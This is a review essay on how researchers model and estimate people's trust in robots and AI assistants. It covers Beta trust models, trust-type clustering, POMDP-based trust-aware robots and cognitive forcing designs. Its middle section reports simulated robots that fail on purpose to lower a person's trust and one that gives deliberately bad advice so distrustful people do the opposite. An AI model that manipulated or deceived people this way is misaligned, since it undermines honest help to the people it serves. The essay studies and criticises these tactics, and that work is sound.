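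The prior matters a great deal at first. If the detector makes no mistakes in the first ten trials, a new user's ratings contain no information about wᶠ, and the program has to predict that user's reaction to failure from other people's reactions. If the detector is 90% reliable, this will happen to about 35% of users, the same users whose reaction to a first failure the designer would most like to know.

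Guo and Yang treated each of the 39 participants in turn as the new user and the other 38 as earlier users. The model's typical error was 7.2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.1 for Lee and Moray's 1992 time-series model and 13.9 for Optimo, a probabilistic model by Xu and Dudek. Optimo normally also uses the person's behaviour, such as when they take over, but Guo and Yang removed this input so that all three models had the same information. That makes the comparison cleaner but puts Optimo at a disadvantage. They also did not test the simplest method, repeating the person's last rating until a new one arrives, which might have been hard to beat because most participants' trust levelled off.

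Frequent ratings reduced the error more than a long initial period did. When participants gave a rating every 2 trials instead of every 25, the error fell from 8.5 points to 5.9. Lengthening the initial period from 5 trials to 40 reduced it only from 7.6 to 6.8.

Other researchers have since used the model to estimate trust between questionnaires. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, for example, uses people's eye movements to predict the model's continuous estimate of their trust. This assumes that the model describes each participant reasonably well, which is not true for some people.

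### How the three groups arise

When Guo and Yang plotted predictions against actual ratings, they saw that the poor fits were not all alike. They therefore grouped participants by the model's prediction error for each person and the average logarithm of that person's trust. They used k-means clustering, which divides people into a chosen number of groups so that each person is close to the centre of their own group. Three groups seemed enough, because a fourth reduced the spread within groups only a little.

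Guo and Yang named the largest group Bayesian decision makers. These participants' trust rises and falls with the agent's performance and settles over time, so the model predicts it well. Disbelievers report low trust throughout, and four of the 39 participants almost always gave very low ratings. Oscillators' trust swings widely and does not settle, so the model predicts it poorly.

The choice of the two numbers largely determines which groups appear. Logarithms stretch the bottom of the scale, so a difference between trust of 0.01 and 0.05 counts almost three times as much as one between 0.5 and 0.9. This makes people with near-zero ratings stand out. Oscillators are defined as the people for whom the model works badly, so they could include someone whose trust follows an orderly pattern that the model cannot produce.

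The name "Bayesian decision maker" is also misleading. Strict Bayesians would weigh successes and failures equally, but members of this group only have to be predictable. The group can include both someone who forgives every error and someone who reacts severely to each one, because the sorting does not use wˢ and wᶠ.

The types of trust that researchers find depend on how they sort people. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes grouping people by how strongly and how quickly their trust responds to events. *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* fits a model of hidden trust states to behaviour and found that two groups worked best, "Followers" with a high propensity to trust automation and "Preservers" with a low one. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* describes oscillating, stable and drifting trust, but only as typical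 examples. Large swings in trust appear in more than one of these studies, but there is little reason to think people come in exactly three kinds.

### A larger experiment with a poor detector

Hyesun Chung and X. Jessie Yang repeated the sorting with more people in *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2024). Their 130 participants did a tracking task while looking for threats. An automated detector showed a red display and announced "Danger" when it found a threat, and otherwise showed a green display and announced "Clear". It was right only 62–70% of the time. Participants rated their trust in the detector in each of 100 trials. Clustering grouped 91 participants as Bayesian decision makers (70%), 25 as disbelievers (19%) and 14 as oscillators (11%).

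Chung and Yang published the average values of the four parameters for each group. With these values, 70 successes and 30 failures raise a Bayesian decision maker's trust from about 0.64 to about 0.68 and lower a disbeliever's from about 0.18 to about 0.16. Both groups' trust is therefore mostly set before the first trial, and the 100 trials widen the gap between them from about 0.46 to about 0.52.

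The detector succeeded in 70% of these trials, so trust could rise to 0.68 only if a failure carried at most about a tenth more weight than a success. For trust to fall from 0.18 on the same record, a failure must have carried more than ten times the weight of a success. According to the model, then, disbelievers started with low trust and could lose more of it even when the detector was right twice as often as it was wrong.

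However, these averaged parameters do not describe any actual person. Suppose one user starts with α₀ = 1 and β₀ = 9, for a trust of 0.10, and another starts with α₀ = 90 and β₀ = 10, for a trust of 0.90. Their average trust is 0.50, but averaging their parameters gives 45.5 and 9.5, for a trust of 0.83, because the user with the larger parameters has more influence on the result. The group figures help show how the model works, but an agent that gave every disbeliever the same four values would be wrong about most of them.

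Before the task, participants completed questionnaires that covered 28 trait dimensions. The groups differed on seven of them:

| Trait | What it measures | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Masculinity | Support for traditional views of men and women | Oscillators highest |
| Positive affect | Cheerfulness, enthusiasm and energy | Oscillators highest |
| Extraversion | Being outgoing and energetic | Oscillators highest |
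| Neuroticism | Tendency to anxiety, anger and frustration | Disbelievers highest |
| Intellect | Broad interests and imagination | Disbelievers lowest |
| Performance expectancy | Belief that the system will improve one's work | Disbelievers lowest |
| High expectations | Belief that automation is almost perfect | Disbelievers lowest |

Chung and Yang found that disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking for themselves. Checking can gain them points by catching the detector's errors, but it also takes attention away from the tracking task, so they can lose points by steering badly.

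### Whether disbelief was a mistake

Disbelievers were arguably more reasonable about this detector than Bayesian decision makers, although the labels suggest the opposite. Threats were so rare that a participant who never reported one would have been right more often than a participant who followed the detector, which was 62–66% reliable. Anyone who judged the detector by whether it improved on never reporting a threat had good reason to rate it low.

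The detector is still useful. Suppose 30 of 100 trials contain a threat, and the detector catches 20 of these and correctly clears 45 of the 70 safe trials. It is right 65 times, whereas someone who always answers "clear" is right 70 times but misses all 30 threats. Of the detector's 45 alarms, 20 are real, so an alarm raises the chance of a threat from 30% to 44%, and a "clear" lowers it to 18%. The best use of such a detector is to look more carefully after an alarm. It therefore helps to distrust the detector enough to check its alarms, but not so much as to ignore the information they provide.

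It is also unclear what a trust rating of 0.16 means, but disbelievers probably meant that the detector didn't help them, which is a legitimate answer since trust is about whether an agent helps. They are unlikely to have been estimating its accuracy, because a detector with two possible answers that was right only 16% of the time would be very useful to anyone who did the opposite. Similarly, the Bayesian decision makers' rating of 0.68 is only weak evidence that their trust was well calibrated, because it is close to the detector's reliability only on average.

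### How well seven traits predict the group

Chung and Yang next tried to predict each person's group from the seven traits, so that a designer could know what kind of user to expect before the first interaction. They trained a decision tree, which sorts people using a series of questions about their scores, and reported 70% accuracy. A version of the work was published in February 2026 as *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*.

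A program that ignored the traits and called everybody a Bayesian decision maker would be right for 91 of 130 people, also 70%. Chung and Yang answer that overall accuracy is the wrong measure when the groups are so unequal in size, and that the tree can detect the smaller groups. It found 88% of the disbelievers and all of the oscillators, while the program that gave everyone the same label would find none. Their point is fair, because a designer who wants to give disbelievers extra encouragement has to find them first.

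But the tree misclassifies many of the Bayesian decision makers, who are the majority. The percentages correspond to 22 of the 25 disbelievers and all 14 oscillators. If the tree was right about 91 people in total, it correctly identified only 55 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers and put the other 36 in the wrong group. About half of the people it labelled as disbelievers or oscillators would then be neither. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the agent uses the label. An unnecessary reminder is a small nuisance, but withholding advice from supposed disbelievers would harm those who had been misclassified.

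Judging by the percentages, the researchers also seem to have scored the tree partly on people it was trained on. If they had held back a fifth of the participants for testing, the test group would have included about five disbelievers, and no score out of five comes to 88%. A tree can memorize quirks of the people it was trained on, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new people.

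Chung and Yang also ran a stricter test of other algorithms on 26 people held back from training. The best algorithm classified 19 of them correctly. Guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker should have been right for 18, so using the traits improved on that guess by one person.

The researchers also picked the seven traits from 28 dimensions they compared, so at the usual 5% threshold they could expect one or two significant differences even if none of the traits mattered. Seven is well above that, so they are unlikely all to be accidents, but there is no way to tell from the data which ones are. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0018 here. The smallest *p*-value was 0.008, so none of the traits passes. The correction is severe, especially when traits are related to each other, but with only 14 oscillators,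 that group's average scores are imprecise anyway, with a margin of error of more than half a standard deviation in each direction.

### Which findings have held up

An earlier experiment provides some independent evidence about the traits. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked 45 people to search 100 simulated houses with a drone that used a running estimate of their trust to choose its advice. At each house, the drone recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. The researchers counted its advice as a success if following it would have given a better immediate result than doing the opposite. They fitted the same Beta model, sorted people by the same two numbers and again chose three groups.

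The model was less accurate here than in the first drone experiment, with a typical error of 12.7 points compared with 6.4. This was despite participants giving 20 initial ratings instead of 10, and later ratings at the same interval, which here was every 5 houses. One likely reason is that success was harder to define. Participants had to balance the soldier's health against the time taken, and someone who cares mostly about speed may consider advice good when the formula counts it as a failure.

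The trait results agree with Chung and Yang's only in part:

| Trait | Bhat and colleagues (45 people) | Chung and Yang (130 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High expectations | Disbelievers lowest | Disbelievers lowest |
| Extraversion | Disbelievers lowest | Oscillators highest |
| Agreeableness | Disbelievers lowest, barely significant | Not among the seven |
| Intellect | No significant difference (*p* = 0.08) | Disbelievers lowest |
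| Neuroticism | No significant difference | Disbelievers highest |

Of the traits linked to the trust groups, high expectations of automation, one part of the perfect automation schema, have the best support. The link runs in the same direction in both experiments, and in Bhat and colleagues' data it just passes the Bonferroni correction for eight trait comparisons (*p* = 0.006). It is also plausible, because someone who expects little of machines will probably start with low trust in a particular one. Disbelievers are therefore not, on the whole, people who expected perfect automation and were disappointed. The evidence for broader traits, including masculinity and positive affect, is much weaker. Yang was an author of all three clustering studies, so researchers who did not devise the groups still need to test them.

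The closest recent test comes from the three-task experiment with a language-model assistant. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed its data from 240 people. The same researchers had first reported that people changed their beliefs by only about half the recommended amount, but the individual trials showed that 67.3% of belief reports had not changed at all. Among those that did change, the average change was about 95% of the Bayesian amount. This average excludes the unchanged reports, so it does not show that anyone was a nearly perfect learner, but "people update by half" is clearly a poor description of most trials.

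When a person's report stays the same, the data don't show whether they learned nothing or changed their mind by, say, 2 points and didn't bother to move the slider. Still, participants who never changed their reports had received feedback just as surprising as everyone else's, and their estimates of the assistant's accuracy were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and end of a task. The other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

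This finding exposes a weakness in Guo and Yang's groups. If someone sets the slider to 70 on the first trial and never moves it again, the Beta model would fit them almost perfectly. Because their error would be small and their trust fairly high, the clustering would put them among the Bayesian decision makers. That group may therefore contain both people who learn from the agent's record and people who ignore it, and only the learners will notice if the agent gets worse.

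Biswas and colleagues also looked for traits that might explain whose trust reports stayed flat. None of AI literacy, need for cognition or propensity to trust automation predicted this. Participants whose reports stayed flat in one task were more likely to stay flat in another, but many had flat reports in only one of the three tasks. Chung and Yang studied different traits and patterns, so this result does not refute theirs, but it does count against assuming that a person's pattern of trust stays the same from one agent to the next.

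A few early ratings probably identify a person's trust pattern better than a personality questionnaire does. In Chung and Yang's experiment, the average starting trust of Bayesian decision makers and disbelievers differed by 46 points, which should usually show up in the first few ratings. Guo and Yang's model also needed only five initial ratings, followed by one every ten trials, to come within 1 point of the accuracy it reached with forty. Oscillators take longer to identify because a single jump in trust could have many causes. A questionnaire could still be worth using for them, but they are the smallest group and the one with the thinnest evidence about traits.

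## A table-clearing robot and a reconnaissance assistant that estimate trust

Most agents can't ask a person for even five trust ratings. A robot reaching for a wine glass can only watch what the person does, estimate from that how much they trust it, and choose its next move. Two early systems, a robot arm that cleared a table and an assistant that advised people on simulated reconnaissance missions, did this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden.

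### How a POMDP works

A POMDP divides a task into steps. At each step the task is in some *state*, part of which the agent cannot see. For example, the table-clearing robot can see which objects are left on the table, but not how much the person trusts it. The agent takes an *action* and makes an *observation*, such as whether the person intervenes. It also receives a *reward*, a number the designer chose to represent how good the result is.

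The agent cannot observe part of the state, so it keeps a *belief*, which gives a probability for each possible value of that part. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every belief. Solving the POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. This requires a model of how likely each observation is in each state and how states change from one step to the next.

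Here is one belief update with invented numbers. A person's trust is either high or low, and the robot starts with a 60% belief that it is high. When the robot reaches for a glass, people with high trust intervene 20% of the time and people with low trust 70% of the time. This person intervenes. Out of 100 people like this, 60 would have high trust, and 12 of them would intervene. The other 40 would have low trust, and 28 of them would intervene. So only 12 of the 40 people who intervene have high trust:

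P(high trust, given an intervention) = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.30

The robot's estimate falls from 60% to 30%, although the person may trust it as much as before. If they had let the robot carry on, the estimate would have risen to 80%. The update then accounts for changes in the person's trust. If seeing the robot succeed moves a quarter of low-trust people to high trust, the estimate rises again, from 80% to 85%.

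With the same numbers, a robot can score more by planning ahead. Suppose the glass is worth 3 points if the person lets the robot take it and nothing if they intervene. At the start, there is a 60% chance that the person will allow it, so the glass is worth 1.8 points on average. If the robot first moves three plastic bottles successfully, its estimated probability that the person's trust is high rises to 83%, and the glass is then worth about 2.1 points on average. A robot that considers only the current step will take the glass first because it offers the most points.

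### The table-clearing robot

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that plans in this way. It had to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time it moved towards an object, the person could either let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The team scored points as follows:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes |
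|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

To find out how people react, the researchers collected data from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot and chose whether to intervene. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it often failed. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 at the start and after every object. Chen and colleagues then fitted an equation to the changes in trust:

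Next trust = *a* × current trust + *b* + random variation

The values of *a* and *b* depend on what just happened, for example whether the robot moved a bottle or dropped the glass. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or dropped slightly when the person intervened. The higher someone's trust was, the more of it they lost when the robot failed.

Another equation connects trust with behaviour. The more a person trusts the robot, the higher they put its probability of success, *p*, and the chance that they let it continue is

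S(*p* × points for success + (1 − *p*) × points for failure)

where S is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. For the wine glass, someone who thinks the robot will succeed 90% of the time lets it continue with a probability of 86%. For someone who puts success at 50%, the probability is only 5%. The formula works less well for bottles. It implies that a person who is certain of success will still intervene 27% of the time, whereas in the later experiments people generally left the bottles to the robot even when their trust was low.

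Including trust improved the model's fit to people's choices only slightly, raising the log-likelihood from −156.40 to −153.37. The Akaike information criterion, a standard correction for complexity, takes off one unit for each extra parameter. The trust-based model has at least three more parameters, so the correction cancels almost the whole gain. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor fit of both versions to the "large variance among different users".

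They then tested the trust-aware robot against one that ignored trust, with 201 people online and 20 in the laboratory. The robot that ignored trust went for the glass first, then the can and the bottles. The trust-aware robot, which had no access to participants' trust ratings, began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Neither robot dropped anything, so every intervention lost the team points.

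People intervened less with the trust-aware robot. Online, their intervention rate was 54% lower for the can and 31% lower for the glass. In the laboratory, nobody took the can away from it, and interventions on the glass were 71% lower. The test statistics imply that the team's score improved by about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 in the laboratory. The online figure is more reliable because the laboratory groups had only ten people each.

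Average trust over the session did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early successes affecting trust more than later ones, so the robot that started with the glass gained a lot of trust whenever people let it try. The trust-aware robot scored better because people had already seen it succeed several times when it reached for the glass. A robot with a fixed rule of "bottles first, glass last" might have done about as well without estimating trust. The experiments did not include such a robot, so they are stronger evidence for the order than for the value of estimating trust.

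### When more trust makes the team worse

With the reliable robot, the team had nothing to gain from lower trust. Chen and colleagues next simulated a robot that would drop the wine glass 90% of the time. If the person lets this robot try, the team loses 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9). If the person intervenes, the team loses nothing, so it does best when the person trusts the robot too little to let it touch the glass.

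The researchers also allowed the simulated robot to fail on purpose. It first reached for the fish can to test the person's trust. If the person intervened, the robot inferred low trust and went for the glass without failing on purpose. If the person let it take the can, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would probably step in when it reached for the glass.

This trick is worthwhile only if the bottles are worth few points. The researchers had cut the reward for each bottle from 1 point to 0.3, so failing with all three lost at most 0.9 points. To make up for that loss, the failures have to make the person about 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot. At the original reward, the drop would have to be about 38 percentage points.

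A version of the robot that maximized trust instead of points also reached for the glass early, when the person was most likely to intervene and had less trust to lose if it broke. It then worked on raising trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs each, it averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the version that maximized points. The difference is only about 0.06 standard deviations and is statistically significant because there were so many runs. Maximizing trust can therefore lower a team's score, though the loss here was small. No human participant met a robot that failed on purpose. A robot that can speak could instead simply warn people that it often drops glasses.

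Besides failing on purpose, a robot can exploit low trust by giving bad advice to people who will do the opposite. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that advises a person whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. Using the Beta model of trust, it compares the assumption that distrustful people ignore the robot's advice with the assumption that they do the opposite. Under the second assumption, a person whose trust is 0.2 goes against the robot's recommendation 80% of the time, so a robot that expects danger will get them to wear the gear far more often by advising against it. The bad advice also lowers their trust further, so the trick works more reliably at the next building.

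Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a bonus for actions that increase trust, large at first and smaller later in the mission. In their simulations, the bonus helped the robot build trust with little loss of performance. Rewarding trust for its own sake is odd after the table-clearing result, but more trust was usually justified here because the robot judged danger better than the person did. The same bonus would be harmful in an unreliable robot, such as one that drops nine glasses out of ten.

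### The reconnaissance assistant

An agent can also change how much people rely on it by showing them more or less information. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*. Their participants searched 15 buildings on each simulated mission and chose light or heavy armour before entering each one. Half the buildings contained gunmen. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. A robot scouted each building first and recommended which armour to wear, and its recommendation was right 70% of the time.

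The robot's reports had three levels of transparency. The low level gave only its finding and recommendation. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected, and the high level added seven thermal images from inside the building, which people could judge for themselves.

The POMDP had two hidden quantities, trust and workload, and each could be low or high. The assistant inferred trust from whether the person followed its recommendation, and workload from how long they took to decide. The robot's findings determined the recommendation, so the assistant controlled only its transparency. Greater transparency gives the person more information, which can prevent mistakes but takes time to read.

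Akash and colleagues estimated the model from 196 online participants, who each did one mission at each level of transparency. About 87% began in the high-trust state. People in that state agreed with the recommendation 98% of the time, and people in the low-trust state rejected it more than 99% of the time. Responses took an average of about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3 seconds under high workload.

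With those figures, the trust estimate mostly reflects the person's last decision. If we ignore any change in trust between buildings, a single rejection lowers the estimated probability of high trust from 87% to 13%, and a single agreement then raises it to 98%. Someone who trusts the robot but refuses its advice to wear light armour, because they can see a gunman in its thermal images, counts as distrustful even though they are using the robot as its designers would want.

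The scoring also made full trust a mistake. When the robot recommended light armour, gunmen were still present 30% of the time, so following the advice cost 9 seconds on average, while heavy armour always cost 7. Without counting the time that people took to decide, the main strategies compare like this:

| Strategy | Average per building | Mission of 15 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the robot | 8 seconds | 120 seconds |
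| Always wear heavy armour | 7 seconds | 105 seconds |
| Always choose the right armour | 5 seconds | 75 seconds |

Someone who ignored the robot and always wore heavy armour would do better than someone who always trusted it. To do better still, people needed the sensor bar or the images to tell the robot's good recommendations from its bad ones.

The assistant's policy partly reflected this. When it recommended heavy armour, where a mistake wasted only 4 seconds, it chose the level of transparency most likely to raise or keep trust. When it recommended light armour and trust was probably high, it showed more information to make people less likely to follow a bad recommendation. So this assistant also acted to lower trust, but it used accurate information instead of staged failures.

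However, the model represented only how often people complied, treating a rejection as equally likely whether the recommendation was right or wrong. It could therefore correct how much people relied on the assistant, but it couldn't represent them getting better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, which is probably the main benefit of looking at thermal images.

Akash and colleagues tested three versions of the policy in two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people. The versions differed in how much weight they gave to correct decisions compared with fast ones. One version weighted them equally, so a second lost through the wrong armour counted the same as a second spent thinking, and the assistant never used high transparency. The other two versions counted a second lost through the wrong armour about 10 and 19 times as much as a second spent thinking, and used high transparency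 when trust was very probably high.

Among the fixed levels, high transparency led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. All three adaptive versions fell between fixed high and fixed low transparency on both measures. The middle version led to better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency. The adaptive assistant therefore let designers choose a compromise between speed and accuracy, but it did not beat the fixed levels on both at once. Showing the thermal images at a few randomly chosen buildings would also give a compromise, and Akash and colleagues did not test whether adapting to the person works better. Their model was also handicapped because they estimated it from missions with constant transparency and then used it to switch transparency from one building to the next.

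### What the systems know about the person present

Both systems learned how people in general behave before they met the person they were working with:

| System | Learned from earlier participants | Estimated for the person present |
|---|---|---|
| Table-clearing robot | How each outcome changes trust, and how trust affects interventions | Current trust, from 1 to 7 |
| Reconnaissance assistant | How trust and workload change, and how they affect compliance and response time | Whether trust and workload are currently low or high |

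Neither system learned anything lasting about the individual. Akash and colleagues explicitly assume that one model can represent the whole population. An agent like this can detect that someone's trust has dropped, but it can't tell whether that person loses trust easily.

The robot would misjudge someone who trusts it but always insists on carrying glasses themselves. Their interventions have nothing to do with trust, yet with the invented numbers from the belief update, two in a row would lower the robot's estimate from 60% to 11%. The robot would then try to win trust that it already had. Guo and Yang avoided this problem by fitting their model to each person separately, but they needed trust ratings to do it.

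### What later work found about differences between users

The two systems date from 2018 and 2020, and later researchers have used similar models for other tasks. *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes a robot that collects objects and uses a POMDP to decide when to ask its human supervisor for help. In experiments with people, it outperformed a version that ignored trust, and participants trusted it more afterwards.

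In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) asked people in a simulated hospital to send a robot out with medicines on its own or steer it themselves. They pooled the data from 16 people into one model and estimated that 94% began with low trust, whereas 87% of the reconnaissance participants had begun with high trust. They suggest that the participants' age and the robot failures seen in practice trials may explain the low trust. An agent that took its initial estimate of trust from one of these experiments would be badly wrong in the other.

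The robot gave a different message after each failure, and the researchers estimated how well each message preserved or restored trust. A long explanation was the most likely to restore it, with a 10% chance of moving someone from low trust to high. But restoring trust would have lowered these participants' scores. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so with a robot that succeeded 75% of the time, a delivery was worth 12.5 points on average. Steering the robot by hand always earned 30 points, so letting it work alone was the better choice only if it succeeded at least 87% of the time.

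The 2025 study *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* looked more directly at differences between users. Its 51 participants supervised a group of simulated robots searching for survivors and pressed a button whenever their trust rose or fell. The researchers sorted participants by how their trust responded to good and bad performance. They called 59% "ambivalent" because the two responses were roughly symmetrical, and 33% "pessimistic" because their trust was quick to fall and slow to recover. The remaining 8% showed the reverse and were called "optimistic". The percentages fit a total of 49 people, so the optimistic group probably had only four members.

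The researchers then used data from each person's first session to predict their trust in the second. A single model for everyone had the largest errors. Surprisingly, the models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups had smaller errors than models fitted to each individual. The researchers suggest that some people's trust responded differently in the two sessions, so a model that closely matched one person's first session had fitted details that did not carry over to the second. That fits the earlier finding that people who never adjusted their trust reports in one task often did so in another. But the comparison seems to use the largest error for any one person, and the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 49, whichever model is better.

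Groups may also need different responses from the robot. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a delivery robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. The robot then apologized for the failure. Optimistic participants accepted a single error as normal and hardly cared about the apology. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct its mistake than about hearing it apologize.

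Other researchers have looked for better evidence about the person working with the robot. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) used indicators such as body language to predict, with 84% accuracy, which of two robot movements a person would prefer in a joint chemistry task. The study did not test a robot that adjusts its movements using these predictions.

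In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) estimated whether a human driver thinks a self-driving car will give way, rather than estimating the driver's trust. A driver who learns that the car always gives way may stop letting it merge. Earlier controllers prevented this by behaving unpredictably, which made people trust them less. The new controller balances influencing the driver against behaving predictably. It drove about as well as the unpredictable controllers, and participants trusted it significantly more.

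### Keeping trust sufficient

Most of these systems treat trust as a means to a higher score or as something to repair after a failure. Another approach is to decide how much trust a task needs and keep trust from falling below that level. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) wrote such a requirement into the instructions for a simulated self-driving car. The car had to visit three junctions in order without the passenger's trust falling below 2 out of 7, and on arrival there had to be at least a 50% probability that trust was 6 or 7.

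In a driving simulator with 21 people, routes planned around trust met all the conditions 85% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the shortest routes. The difference is about 3 routes in 40, which could easily be due to chance. The trust requirement is also one-sided, because it sets a high level of trust on arrival as the goal whether or not that trust is warranted.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a more flexible version, called trust satisficing, for robots in dangerous work such as search and rescue. It means keeping trust good enough for the job at hand instead of as high as possible. Hunt and other colleagues introduced the idea in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023), using the image of a ladder that teammates climb up or down as the situation demands. When the task changes, trust can become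 insufficient even if nothing has failed. A team may trust a robot enough to let it map an empty building alone, but not enough to let it decide whether to abandon its search and help a civilian.

The robot or its teammates would monitor signs of trust throughout a mission and compare them with what the task requires. The robot can try to raise trust that is too low, such as by explaining itself, or warn people of its limits when they trust it too much. The team can also give a person more control, which reduces the trust it needs without changing anyone's attitude. For example, a robot that drops nine glasses out of ten could leave the glass to a person, rather than first failing with the bottles to lower that person's trust.

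Webb and Hunt describe a framework, not a working system, and give no method for calculating how much trust a task requires. Trust is also hard to monitor during a mission, since rescuers cannot stop to fill in questionnaires. One possible sign of trust is how closely people's movements match a robot's. In an experiment with 22 people and two robots, changes in participants' trust were correlated with how well their movements matched those of the robot they used most. But the experimenters had deliberately interrupted communications for some participants, which could have reduced both trust and coordination directly. If so, movement would be a much weaker guide to trust on missions where communications keep working.

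## Choosing the kind of AI help by a person's thinking style

Even if an agent keeps someone's trust at the right level, that person may still be unable to tell its good advice from its bad. They have to examine the advice to do that, and some people do so more readily than others. Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort, was not reliably related to delegation in the three-task experiment. But other researchers have used it to choose the form of an AI's help, because they expected people with a low need for cognition to need a different kind of help from people with a high one.

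### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people form a general opinion of an AI and act on that, rarely studying its explanations one by one. As a remedy, the researchers borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts a doctor who might settle on a diagnosis too quickly.

The 199 online participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and pick a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrate. Three designs made people think before using this advice. One showed the advice only on request, another asked for the person's own answer first, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. Two ordinary designs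 showed the advice and explanation immediately. Some participants worked without AI.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other. Together they gave these results for finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrate:

| Design | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Ordinary explanations | 64% | 8% | 56% |
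| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall performance did not improve. Based on the figures, people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, so forcing seems to have made them a little more sceptical of good advice too. Measured on the complete answer, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

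Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less on average, but these differences were not significant. People who trusted and liked the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so choosing the most popular design could easily encourage over-reliance.

Buçinca and colleagues then split participants at the median score for need for cognition:

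| When the AI was wrong | High: ordinary | High: forcing | Low: ordinary | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Gave a completely correct answer | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Surprisingly, people high in need for cognition followed the AI's errors more often, partly because people low in the trait more often chose a different wrong ingredient. The researchers concluded that forcing helped the high group more, because its drop in over-reliance and its gain in completely correct answers were both significant, and neither was in the low group. They reasoned that people who enjoy thinking process information more deeply, so they make better use of a chance to stop and think.

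The evidence for this difference is weaker than it sounds. The groups' gains in finding the right ingredient were similar, at 21 and 17 points. Their gains in completely correct answers differed by 6 points, with a standard error of about 4, so the difference could be due to chance. The high group also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while the low group did not mind them. The researchers therefore suggested making forcing stricter for people low in need for cognition and using it only in the few cases where it would probably improve the decision.

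### Learning a policy from recorded decisions

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that chooses the kind of help to give based on a person's thinking style. Participants read about a fictional person, such as a cook who wants to become more flexible, and decided which of two sets of exercises was better for that person. For each question, the system could give no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation.

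The system chose according to a state with five parts:

| Part of the state | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Participant's need for cognition | Low or high |
| Topic that decides the question | Intensity, goal, medical condition or safety |
| AI's recommendation | Right or wrong |
| Participant's record so far on this topic | Low or high |
| Participant's score on an opening test | Low or high |

This gives 64 possible states. The reward combines accuracy now with learning that shows up later:

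Reward = (1 − λ) × *p* + λ × *d*

Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they later correctly answer a test question on the same topic without help. Setting λ to 0 rewards only accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

To find out which help works in which state, the researchers recorded 142 people answering 24 questions each with help chosen largely at random. They then used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with a value for each kind of help in each state. For every recorded answer, it adjusts one value:

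New value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next state − old value)

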